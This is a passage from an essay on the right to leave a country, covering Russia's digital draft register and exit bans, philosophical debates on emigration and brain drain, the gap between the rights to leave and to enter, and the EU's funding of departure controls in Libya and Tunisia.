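Next, an enlistment office enters a summons in the register. *Russia’s Fall Draft to Use Digital-Only Summons in Moscow* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that the law counts the summons as delivered seven days later, even if the man has not read it. He can be in breach even without an account on the state's online portal or an internet connection.

The travel ban starts earlier, on the day the office enters the summons, as EUAA's *Delivery of conscription summonses* explains. For up to a week, then, a man can be barred from leaving because of a summons that the law does not yet treat him as having received. Border officers see the ban in their own system and turn him back. That system also automatically sends entry data to the enlistment office, so his attempt is recorded.

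If he still has not reported after 20 days, the law adds bans on driving, taking out loans and registering property or a business. He can get the travel ban lifted by reporting to the enlistment office, or by appealing against both the summons and the ban. Stanovaya (2023), in *Russia’s New Conscription Law Brings the Digital Gulag Much, Much Closer*, pointed out that a man who appeals will probably be under the restrictions before anyone hears his case. She thought the state wanted to control people's conduct without involving them, their lawyers or the courts.

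The system took longer to work in practice than the law suggested. Meduza's *St. Petersburg man barred from leaving Russia after receiving draft notice* (2026) dates the test launch to September 2024 and full operation to May 2025. The first report of a refusal at an airport came only in September 2025, from the Russian investigative outlet IStories (2025). A group that helps conscientious objectors questioned whether the documents were genuine. In December, a lawyer quoted in Meduza's *Russia’s conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025) said that most men with a summons could still leave without trouble.

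Enforcement tightened in 2026. In April a man from St Petersburg tried to leave through Belarus, which has no routine passport checks on its border with Russia and had long been a safe way out. Border guards took him off his transport. He then reached Minsk by train, but airport officers stopped him from flying to Tbilisi and, two days later, to Yerevan. He received nothing in writing, just as OVIR had rarely issued written refusals. The objectors' group concluded that the two countries' border services had begun to share data.

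The best figures come from Go Through the Forest, a project that helps Russians avoid the war. *In Russia, conscripts are increasingly not allowed to leave the country* gives its count of conscripts who tried to leave directly from Russia in 2026:

| Period | Tried to leave | Got out | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 18 August | 50 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 19–31 August | 23 | 9 | 14 | 61% |

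These numbers are small, and the true share of refusals is probably lower because men who expect problems are more likely to contact the project. The jump within two weeks is still striking. *In Russia, conscripts are increasingly not allowed to leave the country* also reports that the bans are enforced inconsistently. One man checked the register before his flight and found no ban, but border control refused him, and the ban appeared in the register minutes later. Another got his enlistment office to cancel the restriction, but border guards refused him two days later because their system still showed it. A third crossed into Kazakhstan by land with a ban in force.

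The ban is supposed to apply only to conscripts aged 18 to 30 without a deferment. But in September 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that a 24-year-old reservist from the Rostov region could not leave because the register showed the wrong status for his summons. Meduza thinks the measures are clearly also meant for a future mobilisation, though the law does not mention one. Vladimir Putin has dismissed talk of a new mobilisation as nonsense.

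A fixed rule produces the ban once a summons is entered in a database, so none of this requires artificial intelligence. The police do use AI to look for men inside the country. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Drafts* (2025) reports a rights group's account of a 19-year-old whom police detained in the metro while he was contesting his draft in court. According to the group, enlistment offices mark men who appeal as if they were draft dodgers, and the cameras then pick them out. EUAA's *Conscription quotas and raids* says that most of the men detained in raids in spring 2025 had been identified by cameras or found at home or at work. An activist quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Camera shy* (2025) was less sure that the cameras could recognise men who had ignored a summons. If the rights group is right, men risk detention by appealing,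 which is one of the only two ways to get a travel ban lifted.

### The reasons governments give

Defence is the reason governments give most openly. Russia and Ukraine both say they need the men. The argument has some force, because if a state may conscript people, it can hardly let everyone who receives a summons leave. It is weaker for people the army cannot use. Ukraine lowered the mobilisation age to 25 in 2024 and later opened the border to men up to 22, which left men of 23 and 24 too young to be mobilised but still unable to leave.

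Governments also cite the need to protect secrets, as the Soviet Union did. In China, a school can hold a teacher's passport even though no one thinks she knows any secrets. Debts and pending trials are the most common reasons, and democracies use them too. A judge who grants bail often takes the defendant's passport, because a trial does little for the victim if the defendant has fled. Many countries stop people who owe taxes or child support from leaving.

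Public health became another reason during the COVID-19 pandemic. From March 2020 to November 2021, Australia forbade its citizens and permanent residents to leave without an exemption, mainly because returning travellers might bring the virus home and quarantine places were scarce. An Australian court upheld the ban.

The oldest economic reason for restricting departure is the cost of training people who then leave, though governments now seldom state it as bluntly as the Soviet Union did in its education tax. In 2023 Nigerian legislators considered a bill to withhold full licences from doctors until they had practised in Nigeria for five years. Doctors could still have left the country, but they would have had trouble working abroad without a full licence. Doctors' organisations opposed the bill.

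### May a poor country keep its doctors?

Philosophers have concentrated on this last reason, because the people who lose when a doctor leaves may be very poor and very sick.

Gillian Brock makes a careful case for limits on emigration in *Debating Brain Drain* (2015), written with her opponent Michael Blake. She thinks a poor country that trains doctors with public money may require them to work in the country for a year or two after they qualify, provided that its government is reasonably honest, does what it can to meet basic needs, and tells students about the requirement before they start. Their training used money that could have bought medicines, patients badly need them, and they will still be able to emigrate while they are young. Brock would also allow some taxes on people who have left. Her argument does not justify restrictions by a corrupt government that drives its doctors away.

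Anna Stilz reaches a similar result from a different starting point in *Is There an Unqualified Right to Leave?* (2016). She argues that people who live under shared institutions owe one another a fair contribution to keeping those institutions just. In her view, moving away does not always end this duty, so a state may sometimes attach conditions to leaving.

Rich countries say they may keep immigrants out because newcomers can burden the people already there. In *Justice in Migration* (2008), Lea Ypi argues that emigrants can also burden the people they leave behind, so if such burdens justify closing a border to immigrants, they should also justify closing it to emigrants. A government that accepts only the first restriction has to explain why. One possible answer is that refusing a person entry closes one country to her, while refusing her exit closes all the others. This answer assumes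 that some other country will take her.

Blake replies to Brock that a liberal state has authority over people because they live under it, and may not use that authority to force them to keep living under it. He also thinks it is unfair to put the duty on the doctor. Many other people could help her patients, including much richer people abroad, but the state coerces her because she has a useful skill and happens to be in its territory.

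In a 2013 article defending the recruitment of health workers from poor countries, Javier Hidalgo argued that their emigration does not generally seem to worsen health at home, and that they can meet their obligations to compatriots from abroad, for instance by sending money. Michael Clemens had found no sign in African data that the emigration of health workers raised child mortality. The chance to emigrate can also draw more people into the profession, and if these extra workers outnumber those who leave, the country ends up with more than before. Paolo Abarcar and Caroline Theoharides estimated that when the United States offered more visas to nurses from the Philippines, about nine more nurses qualified for every one who left.

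The Philippines may be a favourable case, since its many private nursing schools could expand to meet demand. Brock's argument is strongest for a country that cannot respond that way because it has one medical school with a fixed number of places. Even there, a student who agrees to two years' service and then leaves has broken a contract, and the usual remedy for that is money. Brock's argument therefore justifies asking her to repay the training, but preventing her from leaving would require a real emergency.

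### Which controls would pass the legal test?

North Korea fails the Covenant's test because leaving is the exception there. The Taliban's rule discriminates in a way that the Human Rights Committee gives as an example of a violation. Eritrea could probably defend a travel ban during 18 months of real military service, but not one that lasts as long as the government likes. China has not ratified the Covenant, but some of its rules would do better than others under the same test. A court order that keeps a fraud suspect in the country until trial could pass if a judge reviewed it regularly, but collecting the passports of every teacher in a district could not pass, because nobody has considered whether any particular teacher poses a risk.

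The Covenant's list of purposes does not include the cost of training. A government would have to justify a ban on doctors leaving as a matter of public health or other people's rights, and then show why a repayable loan would not be enough. A ban on engineers leaving would be even harder to fit under any of the listed purposes.

Ukraine's ban has the strongest case for being lawful under the Covenant. The war threatens the life of the nation, and in March 2022 Ukraine formally notified other states that it was suspending some rights, including freedom of movement. But the ban must still be strictly necessary, and the Covenant forbids emergency measures that discriminate solely on the basis of sex. Ukraine can argue that only men need to stay because it drafts only men. This argument is weaker for men the army has no power to draft, and the cabinet's decision to let the youngest men leave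 suggests that the original age range was wider than necessary.

Russia could defend a short ban on a conscript who had received a lawful summons, since the Committee accepted Finland's refusal of a passport to a man avoiding service. The register goes well beyond that, because its ban takes effect before the summons counts as delivered, applies automatically without considering the man's circumstances, and can stay in force after it is cancelled. The European Court of Human Rights condemned automatic bans in the Bulgarian cases for much the same reason. The ban's purpose is also questionable, because the UN General Assembly has condemned the invasion as aggression, and it is odd to call recruitment for it a national security need.

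A Russian conscript can no longer bring this argument to the European Court of Human Rights, but he can still bring it to the Human Rights Committee because Russia remains a party to the Optional Protocol. Cases there often take years, and he may be too old for the draft by the time the Committee publishes its Views.

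## What is a right to leave worth if no country must let you in?

A Russian conscript who gets past the border guards still needs another country to let him in, and no country has to. The Covenant gives everyone the right to leave any country, but the right to enter only their "own country". Mathioudaki (2017) points out in *The Right to Leave a Country* that even a foreigner who is in a country unlawfully is as free to leave it as a citizen.

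The right to return is meant to cover people whom no other country admits. *A Right to Leave but No Right to Enter Elsewhere* (Marques Pedro and Mindus, 2021) traces this idea to a 1963 UN report, which paired leaving with returning so that anyone refused entry elsewhere would still have somewhere to live. That helps an emigrant whose visa runs out, but not someone who left because her own government was trying to kill her. *The Incomplete Right to Freedom of Movement* (Paz) says that for such people the right to return can amount to a death sentence.

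The gap also affects people who face no persecution. Dale (1991), in *The Flying Dutchman Dichotomy*, compared Irish emigrants to the sailor of legend who can never bring his ship to port. Ireland let them leave, but Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States had ended their open-door policies.

### What the 1951 Refugee Convention adds

Article 14 of the Universal Declaration gives everyone a right "to seek and to enjoy" asylum from persecution. An earlier draft said "to seek and be granted", but Britain had the wording changed so that no state would have to grant it.

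The Convention Relating to the Status of Refugees, a 1951 treaty, filled part of the gap. UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, publishes the text in *Convention and Protocol Relating to the Status of Refugees*. The Convention defines a refugee as a person outside her own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. She must also be unable or, because of that fear, unwilling to rely on that country's protection. The Convention at first covered only people affected by events before 1951, but a 1967 protocol removed that limit.

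The Convention's most important rule, non-refoulement, forbids states to send a refugee back, "in any manner whatsoever", to a territory where her life or freedom would be in danger. States cannot exempt themselves from this rule when they join, though it has an exception for refugees who are a danger to the country they are in. States also may not punish refugees for entering illegally if they come directly from the danger and report promptly to the authorities.

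But the Convention does not oblige any state to issue a visa to a refugee or to resettle one who has reached another country. The conference that adopted it only recommended, in its Final Act, that governments keep receiving refugees and work together to find them asylum and possibly resettlement. A state that has a refugee on its territory may also send her to another country if that country agrees to take her and she will be safe there.

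A woman hiding from the police in her own capital is therefore not a refugee under the Convention until she crosses a border. Non-refoulement helps her only once she has reached another state's territory or come under its control. If she wants to fly, the airline will ask for a visa, which no state has to give her. The people best placed to use the Convention are those who can reach a border on foot or in a small boat, and Paz gives strong young men as an example.

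### Evian and the St. Louis

In 1938 hardly any state had accepted even these limited duties, and Germany was forcing its Jews to emigrate. After annexing Austria that March, it opened an office in Vienna to get them out faster. It also took most of what they owned, through a tax on emigrants and ruinous exchange rates. This left them poor and made other countries less willing to admit them, because those countries wanted only immigrants who could support themselves. Germany took this money even though it wanted them gone, whereas the Soviet Union later charged people for leaving because it wanted to keep them.

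President Roosevelt called an international conference on the refugees, and 32 countries met at Evian in France in July 1938. His invitation had promised that no country would have to take more immigrants than its laws already allowed. Most delegates expressed sympathy and explained why their country could do no more. Australia's delegate said that the country had no real racial problem and did not want to import one. The Dominican Republic offered to take up to 100,000 people, but fewer than a thousand reached the settlement it provided. The United States kept its quota of about 27,000 immigrants a year from Germany and Austria. By the middle of 1939 more than 300,000 people were on the waiting list, enough to fill the quota for about eleven years.

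In May 1939 the liner St. Louis left Hamburg for Havana with 937 passengers, almost all of them Jewish refugees. Most had bought Cuban landing permits and planned to wait in Cuba for their turn to enter the United States. Cuba had cancelled the permits a week before the ship sailed, and it let only 28 passengers ashore. The ship then sailed close enough to Florida for passengers to see the lights of Miami. The State Department told them to wait their turn, and Canada did not take them either.

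As the ship headed back to Europe, a Jewish relief organisation persuaded Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands to divide the remaining passengers among them. Germany invaded all of them except Britain within a year, and 254 of the passengers died in the Holocaust.

Bader's inequality applies only to someone who has another place to go, and for several weeks the passengers had none.

The 1951 Convention would have partly helped them. They were outside Germany and had good reason to fear persecution there, so they would have counted as refugees, and a state bound by the Convention could not have sent them from its harbour back to Hamburg. It could still have sent them on to Belgium or France, which looked safe in June 1939. The people on the American waiting list who were still in Berlin and Vienna would not have counted as refugees, because they had not left. More than half of the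 Jews of Germany and Austria got out before Germany banned their emigration in October 1941. Many of the rest had tried to leave but found no country that would take them.

### The Roma at Prague Airport

In July 2001 British immigration officers began checking passengers at Prague Airport, with the Czech government's consent, before they boarded flights to Britain. Czech Roma, who faced discrimination and racist violence at home, had been flying to Britain and claiming asylum when they landed. Czechs could visit Britain without a visa, but British rules did not treat a person who meant to claim asylum as a visitor. An officer who suspected that a passenger meant to do so could refuse permission to enter Britain, and the passenger could not fly.

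Six Roma whom the officers had turned away that month took the British government to court with the support of the European Roma Rights Centre, a campaign group. Three of them had told the officers they would claim asylum and two others had hidden that intention, according to *The Roma Case in the House of Lords*, a summary by Migration Watch UK, which wants less immigration.

The case reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, as *Regina v. Immigration Officer at Prague Airport and another* (2004). The judges held that Britain had not broken the Refugee Convention. The six were still in their own country, so they were not refugees, and the officers had not returned them anywhere. The judges also found no rule of customary international law that required Britain to let the six travel.

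The Roma won their discrimination claim. Officers had questioned them longer and more suspiciously than other passengers, and statistics in the case suggested that Roma were about 400 times as likely as other passengers to be refused. The European Roma Rights Centre (2004) quotes the court as calling the practice "inherently and systematically discriminatory".

Britain could therefore lawfully stop people from setting out to claim asylum, provided it did not single them out by race. It could do so by requiring a visa from everyone of a given nationality, as it had with Slovaks in 1998 after Roma from Slovakia began to arrive. The right to leave did not help the six, because the Czech Republic was not holding them and they could have flown to any other country that would admit them.

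By the time of the judgment, Czech Roma had a right to enter Britain, as all Czech citizens did, because the Czech Republic had joined the European Union in May 2004. Member states had added a right to enter to the right to leave by treaty, but only for each other's citizens.

### Where Soviet Jews went after 1989

During the Cold War, the United States treated almost every Soviet Jew who got out as a refugee. Emigrants left for Vienna on Israeli visas, and those who preferred America went on to Rome to wait for admission. Refugee status was easy to offer while Moscow let few people go. In 1988, as the numbers rose, American officials began to examine each case and refuse some applicants. In autumn 1989 the government closed the route through Vienna and Rome to new applicants, told them to apply in Moscow, and planned for about 50,000 Soviet refugees a year.

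Congress objected to the refusals, and in November 1989 it passed an amendment by Senator Frank Lautenberg. Soviet Jews and evangelical Christians, among others, no longer had to prove a well-founded fear of persecution, but only to say that they feared it and show a "credible basis for concern". The amendment made it easier to qualify as a refugee but did not add places. Congress had also not promised to admit these people when it pressed Moscow, through the Jackson–Vanik amendment, to let them leave.

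Israel had made such a promise. Its Law of Return of 1950 gives every Jew a right to settle there, and since 1970 it has also covered the children and grandchildren of Jews and their spouses. Israel may refuse a few people, such as those with a criminal past who could endanger the public. In Tolts's figures, about one in five emigrants went to Israel in 1989, and more than nine in ten did in 1990. Many would have preferred America, and the Israeli government had long urged Washington to stop taking them. Even so, total emigration nearly tripled in the year after the United States restricted entry, which would hardly have been possible without a country that had to admit them.

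The Law of Return guarantees entry to Israel based on ancestry, so it did not help a Russian with no Jewish family. Israel also does not readmit most of the Palestinians who fled or were driven out in 1948, or their descendants. Paz reads human rights law as giving people born in exile no right to enter the country their parents lost unless they are its nationals. Other lawyers interpret the right to enter one's "own country" more generously.

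### How many places there are

UNHCR's *Mid-Year Trends* counted 41.7 million refugees at the end of June 2026, including 6 million Palestinians. About 65 per cent live in a country next to the one they fled, and 70 per cent have been in exile for five years or more. According to UNHCR's *Figures at a glance*, low- and middle-income countries host 71 per cent of refugees. Another 69.4 million people have fled conflict or violence but remain in their own countries, so the Convention's definition does not cover them.

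Resettlement moves a refugee from the country she first reached to another that has agreed to let her stay. It comes closest to providing the destination that the Convention does not, but it depends on what governments offer. UNHCR's *Projected Global Resettlement Needs 2027* (2026) estimates that 2,369,745 people will need resettlement in 2027. UNHCR (2026) reported in an accompanying briefing that about 37,000 refugees left for a new country with its help in 2025, down from more than 116,000 in 2024. At the 2025 rate, resettling everyone in the 2027 estimate would take about 64 years.

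The estimated need fell by 6 per cent from the year before, partly because deportations and pressure to leave had sent large numbers of Afghans from Iran and Pakistan back to Afghanistan.

Much of the fall in places comes from the United States. The President sets a yearly ceiling on refugee admissions after consulting Congress, but does not need its approval. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Refugee Admissions Program in FY2025 and FY2026* gives a ceiling of 125,000 for each fiscal year from 2022 to 2025, and an initial 7,500 for 2026. President Trump raised the 2026 figure to 17,500 in May to admit more Afrikaners, white South Africans descended mainly from Dutch settlers. Walker (2026) reports in *Almost every refugee Trump admitted in 2026 came from one country* that the United States had admitted 16,292 refugees by the end of September, 16,287 from South Africa and five from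 Afghanistan.

The US refugee ceiling for fiscal 2027 is again 17,500, mostly for Afrikaners, according to Refugee Council USA (2026), a coalition that opposes the policy. The administration said that Afrikaners faced land seizures and other persecution and would be likely to assimilate, according to ABC News' *Trump administration tells Congress it will admit 17,500 white South African refugees* (2026). South Africa's government denies that they are persecuted. UNHCR estimates that Afghans are the largest group in need of resettlement.

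The President's order of May 2026, published in the Federal Register (2026), let the Afrikaners count as refugees without first leaving South Africa. American law has long allowed this exception, and the government also used it for Soviet applicants in Moscow. A state that wants to admit people can therefore take them straight from the country they fear. The Convention permits this but does not require it, so each government can choose whom to help.

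### Is a right to leave without a right to enter incoherent?

The philosopher Phillip Cole thinks a right to leave a country depends on being able to enter another. Jansen (2017), in *The Right to Leave and the Right to Enter*, quotes his argument that nobody can consistently call emigration a fundamental human right and deny that immigration is one too. A person can resign from a chess club without joining another, but a person who leaves a state has to go to another one, because states control nearly all habitable land.

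Marques Pedro and Mindus think the two sides disagree because they describe the same journey differently. Cole's side sees a person making a single movement across a border, while the other side sees two legal events, an exit that concerns one state and an entry that concerns another. Marques Pedro and Mindus quote the legal philosopher John Finnis, who finds it "quite clear" which state has the duty that goes with a right to emigrate, and "quite unclear" that every other community has an equivalent duty to admit people.

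Christopher Heath Wellman, who debated Cole in a 2011 book, takes the second view. He thinks a state may turn foreigners away much as a person may turn down a marriage proposal, because freedom to associate includes freedom to refuse. A person's right to marry forbids the government to stop them, but it does not oblige anyone to marry them. In the same way, the right to leave binds only the state that a person is leaving.

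David Miller, who also defends limits on immigration, concedes more to Cole. He accepts that a right to leave is pointless for someone with nowhere to go. But he thinks one willing host country is enough, so the right does not entitle anyone to enter the country of their choice.

Marques Pedro and Mindus tell the story of Hassan Al Kontar, a Syrian whose case tested both replies in 2018. He was working in insurance marketing in the United Arab Emirates when the civil war began. His passport and work permit expired, and he stayed on illegally because he feared conscription if he went home. The Emirates eventually sent him to Malaysia, one of the few countries that admitted Syrians without a visa. He got stuck in Kuala Lumpur airport because airlines refused to let him board, and when he did reach Cambodia, it sent him back. He slept under a stairwell, ate what the airport staff gave him, and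 on his hundredth day there applied to join NASA's mission to Mars.

On Wellman's view, nobody was violating Al Kontar's right to leave. The Emirates had put him on the plane, and Malaysia was not trying to keep him. That view is consistent, so Cole's charge of incoherence seems too strong. But it means that every state can respect a man's right to leave even while he sleeps under a stairwell because none will admit him. The comparison with marriage also fails for Al Kontar, because a man can stay single if nobody will marry him, but he has nowhere to live lawfully if no state will let him in.

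Al Kontar's case also weakens the reply to Lea Ypi that a refusal of entry, unlike an exit ban, keeps a person out of only one country. Each refusal he met did only that, but together they kept him out of every country except the one he was afraid of. If an exit ban is wrong because it leaves a person with nowhere else to go, the same objection applies to the refusals taken together, even though no single government caused the result.

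Miller's reply does better because it explains both why a nurse whom Canada rejects has no complaint if Australia accepts her and what was wrong in Kuala Lumpur, where Al Kontar had no willing host. But Miller does not require any particular state to be that host. He thinks states should share refugees fairly, and he accepts that a state that has taken its share may refuse more even if others have not taken theirs. He admits this could end in tragedy for some refugees.

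When only one country will take a person in, that country also gains a great deal of power over them. Edward Snowden, who had leaked American intelligence secrets, spent more than five weeks in the transit zone of a Moscow airport in 2013 after the United States cancelled his passport. Russia then gave him asylum, which met Miller's requirement of one willing host but left him too dependent on Russia to challenge it.

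Cole is correct that the right to leave is worth little without somewhere to go, but that does not give everyone a right to enter every country. Each person needs only a guarantee that some decent place will take them, which UniGov's open capital provides in Alexander's archipelago. Jansen concludes that states would need an institution above them to coordinate migration. Without one, each government can say that another should act.

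Hannah Arendt fled Germany in 1933 and had no citizenship until the United States naturalised her in 1951. That year, in *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, she wrote that stateless people had lost something more basic than any particular right. They had lost the "right to have rights", a place in some political community where others would have to answer their claims. Declarations promised rights to every human being, but in practice people could claim them only as members of a state that recognised them. To test whether a person has fallen outside the law, she proposed asking whether committing a small crime would improve his legal position. A stateless man whom the police could deport at any time gained a lawyer and a hearing if he stole something.

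UNHCR counts about 4.7 million stateless people today. Al Kontar was not stateless, but he could not safely use his Syrian citizenship. He depended on volunteers in Canada who were trying to bring him there. In October 2018, Malaysian police arrested him for being in a restricted part of the airport. He spent 58 days in detention, during which Malaysia seemed likely to deport him to Syria. Canada then sped up his application and admitted him as a permanent resident. The next year he began organising a programme to bring refugees stranded on Nauru and Manus Island to Canada.

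## How do destination countries get other states to stop departures?

Canada was free to admit or refuse Al Kontar while he was in Malaysia. It would have had less choice if he had reached a Canadian airport and asked for asylum, because non-refoulement might have forbidden sending him back. Governments that want fewer asylum seekers therefore try to stop people before they arrive, which lawyers call externalisation. They often do this with help from other states or private carriers.

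Macklin (2024), in *Exit Rights, Seamless Borders and the New Carceral State*, describes how Western governments reversed their position on the right to leave. During the Cold War they condemned communist states for keeping people in, and West Germany paid Romania to let people out. They pictured a refugee as a Soviet dissident. Communist exit controls ended after 1990, and by then more asylum seekers were coming from poorer countries outside Europe. Within about two decades, the same governments were helping other states prevent departures. Italy and the European Union now pay Libya and Tunisia to do this.

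### Visas, airlines and the crime of leaving

In *Exit Denied*, McDonnell (2026) imagines a young Sudanese man who wants to escape the war in his country. To travel to Europe lawfully, he needs a visa, which the EU requires from citizens of almost every African country. It refuses as many as 40 to 50 per cent of applicants from Ghana, Nigeria and Senegal. The man cannot even apply, because he has no passport and the embassies have closed.

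Applying for a visa to claim asylum does not help either. A Syrian family from Aleppo tried this at the Belgian embassy in Beirut. In *M.N. v. Belgium* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held that applying at an embassy had not brought them within Belgium's jurisdiction, so the court never considered whether the refusal had exposed them to torture.

The man cannot board a flight without a visa, because destination states fine airlines that carry passengers who lack the right papers. A check-in clerk in effect decides whether he may leave, and has no duty to ask whether he is in danger. The ferry company Hoverspeed challenged the British fines in 1999 and lost. McDonnell notes that the UN Human Rights Committee has expressed concern about how such fines affect the right to leave.

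People can still travel overland, so destination states have also encouraged governments along the way to make leaving a crime. Cameroon, with French help, made it an offence to leave the country intending to enter another unlawfully. In 2015 Niger, under pressure from the EU and in return for aid, passed a law against smuggling that also covered helping people to leave illegally. Bus companies faced penalties for carrying foreigners without papers, even within Niger. The law was unpopular, and the military government repealed it in November 2023, a few months after taking power.

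If he reaches Libya and boards a boat, the Libyan coast guard may intercept him and take him back. This is a pull-back, in which the state people are leaving retrieves them, often at a destination state's request. In a push-back, the destination state's own officers turn them away.

Pull-backs matter because the high seas belong to no state. A person on a boat there has left one country but has not yet asked to enter another. Macklin argues that this gap closes when one state's exit controls join another's entry controls, creating what she calls a "seamless border".

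### Italy and Libya

Italy made its first agreement of this kind with Muammar Gaddafi in 2008. The current one is a memorandum it signed in February 2017 with the weak government that then held Tripoli. Italy agreed to fund, train and equip Libyan border and coast guards, and to support "reception centres" where Libya would hold migrants until it could remove them. The memorandum also promises jobs to replace Libyans' income from smuggling. It mentions human rights in general terms, but Macklin points out that it never uses the words "refugee" or "asylum". EU leaders endorsed the deal and pledged support.

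Libya's coast guard, which Italy helped to build, is formally part of the navy, but Amnesty International's *Tunisia* (2025) describes it as intertwined with militias. Some groups that used to smuggle migrants found that stopping them paid better. Macklin quotes a militia leader who said that in Libya "you are either in the smuggling business or the anti-smuggling business".

Frontex, the EU's border agency, also looks for migrant boats from the air and shares their positions with the Libyan authorities. A Swedish coast guard officer said in 2024 that when his colleagues saw a migrant boat leave Libya, they called the authorities there and tried to persuade them to take it back.

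Libyan law makes irregular departure a crime and allows automatic, indefinite detention for it. The UN mission in Libya found that the authorities hold most detained migrants without charge or trial. Guards and militias have tortured detainees, extorted money from them and forced them to work. The German rescue group Sea-Watch counts 107 violent incidents at sea by Libyan forces in ten years and attributes 80 of them to the coast guard (*2026 is the most violent year in the Mediterranean since 2016*, 2026).

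Officials describe these operations as rescues. Xinhua's *Libyan coast guard rescues 240 migrants* (2026) reports a statement from eastern Libya that its coast guard rescued Bangladeshis, Egyptians, Pakistanis and Ethiopians from eight boats in November. The coast guard handed them to the department that combats illegal migration, which was to send them home. The statement did not mention any chance to ask for asylum, and Libya has never joined the Refugee Convention.

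### The European Union and Tunisia

In July 2023 the EU signed a memorandum with Tunisia, which had become the main departure point for Italy. The EU promised about €105 million for border control and other migration work, plus support for Tunisia's budget and economy. Tunisia promised to take back its citizens who were in Europe unlawfully and to improve coordination of sea rescues. In practice the memorandum gave official approval to pull-backs that were already happening. *Action file Tunisia* (2025), an internal planning paper of the Council of the EU, is more direct than the memorandum. Its first listed objective is to prevent irregular departures.

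Tunisian law also forbids Tunisians to leave without authorisation or from an unofficial crossing point, and allows sentences of up to 20 years for offences connected with irregular departure. The EU is therefore helping Tunisia enforce exit controls on its own citizens, the kind of restriction that Jackson and Vanik wanted to punish.

Tunisia does not want the people it stops to stay. Al-Monitor's *Tunisia repatriates 10000 migrants* (2025) quotes Tunisia's foreign minister assuring European partners that the country "will not become a transit zone". Thousands of people from sub-Saharan Africa were living in tents in the countryside because the authorities had kept them from crossing. Tunisia flew about 7,200 migrants home in 2024 under a programme it calls voluntary, but people living in tents with no lawful way forward have few alternatives. *Chronologie Volume 5*, from the World Organisation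 Against Torture (OMCT), records accounts from September 2025 that the National Guard intercepted five or six boats from Sfax and that the authorities then deported the passengers to Libya.

### How many people are turned back

In 2022, according to figures from the UN's migration agency that Macklin cites, 58,900 people left Tunisia by sea and the authorities returned 26,500 of them, or 45 per cent. Almost three in ten of those returned were Tunisians. Libya took back 24,738 people that year, 31 per cent of those who left its coast.

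Later figures for Libya come from Libya Security Monitor's *14,063 migrants intercepted and returned to Libya this year* (2025), the Mixed Migration Centre's *QMMU 2025 Q4 North Africa* (2026) and Xinhua's *741 migrants intercepted, returned to Libya in one week* (2026):

| Year | People returned to Libya |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,738 |
| 2023 | 17,190 |
| 2024 | 21,762 |
| 2025, to 27 December | at least 26,940 |
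| 2026, to 16 May | 6,811 |

The 2026 figure covers only the first months of the year, before the summer, so it does not show whether interceptions are falling.

Tunisian figures are less complete. The National Guard counted more than 21,000 people stopped or rescued in the first months of 2024, according to Arab News' *Tunisia reports increase in migrant interceptions* (2024). OMCT's *Factsheet Volume 5* (2026) reports that crossings from Tunisia to Italy fell by 75 per cent in 2025, when 88 per cent of all crossings to Italy began in Libya.

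Some of the traffic moved to the Greek island of Crete, where arrivals, mostly from eastern Libya, almost quadrupled in 2025 to 19,857. In response, Greece suspended asylum claims from people arriving from North Africa and began working with the Libyan coast guard, according to the Mixed Migration Centre's *QMMU 2025 Q3 North Africa* (2025).

### Roma in the Western Balkans

The EU can also get a government to restrict exit without paying it. Around 2010 the EU let citizens of most Western Balkan countries visit without a visa. Some Roma from these countries then claimed asylum in the EU, and member states warned that if the claims continued, all citizens of these countries might need visas again. In 2013 the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner reported that border officials in the region were preventing people they thought likely to claim asylum from leaving, which in practice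 meant Roma.

British officers at Prague Airport had singled out Roma in much the same way, but in the Balkans the officers worked for the travellers' own government. They helped the majority keep its visa-free travel by preventing a minority from using it. Macedonia later conceded before the European Court of Human Rights that it had violated the right to leave and had discriminated.

### Why courts struggle

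The European Convention on Human Rights protects people within a state's "jurisdiction", which usually means its territory. In 2009 Italy picked up about 200 people at sea and handed them over in Tripoli without letting them ask for asylum. In *Hirsi Jamaa v. Italy* (2012), the European court held that these people were within Italy's jurisdiction because they were on Italian military ships and under the control of Italian crews. It found that Italy had exposed them to ill-treatment and had expelled them collectively.

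After that judgment, Italy could avoid responsibility by keeping migrants off its ships. Macklin cites the legal scholar Itamar Mann, who says governments read such rulings as advice on where to move the violation so that it falls outside the court's jurisdiction.

*S.S. and Others v. Italy* tested whether this worked. On 6 November 2017 the rescue centre in Rome received a distress call from a dinghy carrying about 150 people, 33 nautical miles off Libya. It alerted all ships nearby and asked Tripoli to coordinate the rescue. A Libyan patrol boat and a Sea-Watch ship both arrived. According to Spijkerboer's *Disneyland Strasbourg* (2025), the Libyan crew's manoeuvres threw people into the water, and the crew beat those who climbed aboard. At least 20 people died. Sea-Watch took 59 to Italy, and the Libyans took 47 back to detention.

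Seventeen survivors argued that Italy was responsible because it had funded and trained the Libyan coast guard, knew how the coast guard behaved, and still asked Tripoli to take charge. In June 2025 the European Court of Human Rights declared the case inadmissible, finding that Italy had not exercised jurisdiction outside its territory (*Inadmissibility decision concerning Italy*, 2025).

The court considered whether Italy had controlled either the area or the people. It held that the Libyan authorities did not depend on Italian support so heavily that Italy controlled those waters. Allinson's *ECtHR clears Italy of responsibility in 2017 Libya pullbacks and deaths* contrasts this with the finding of an Italian court in Catania that Libyan operations took place under the aegis of the Italian navy. The court also held that Italy did not control the Libyan crew, who had ignored an Italian helicopter's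 requests to take more care. It added that treating answering a distress call and passing it on as enough for jurisdiction might discourage states from helping to organise rescues.

Spijkerboer replies that *Hirsi* had already discouraged Italy from picking people up, and that Italy has since tried hard to avoid doing so. He also takes the case for judicial caution seriously, since governments that lose too often may leave the Convention. Biondi (2025), in *A sound legal argument but wrong medium*, thinks the survivors had a good legal theory but weak facts. He points to another incident in which Rome expressly told the Libyans to intercept a boat and kept Sea-Watch away.

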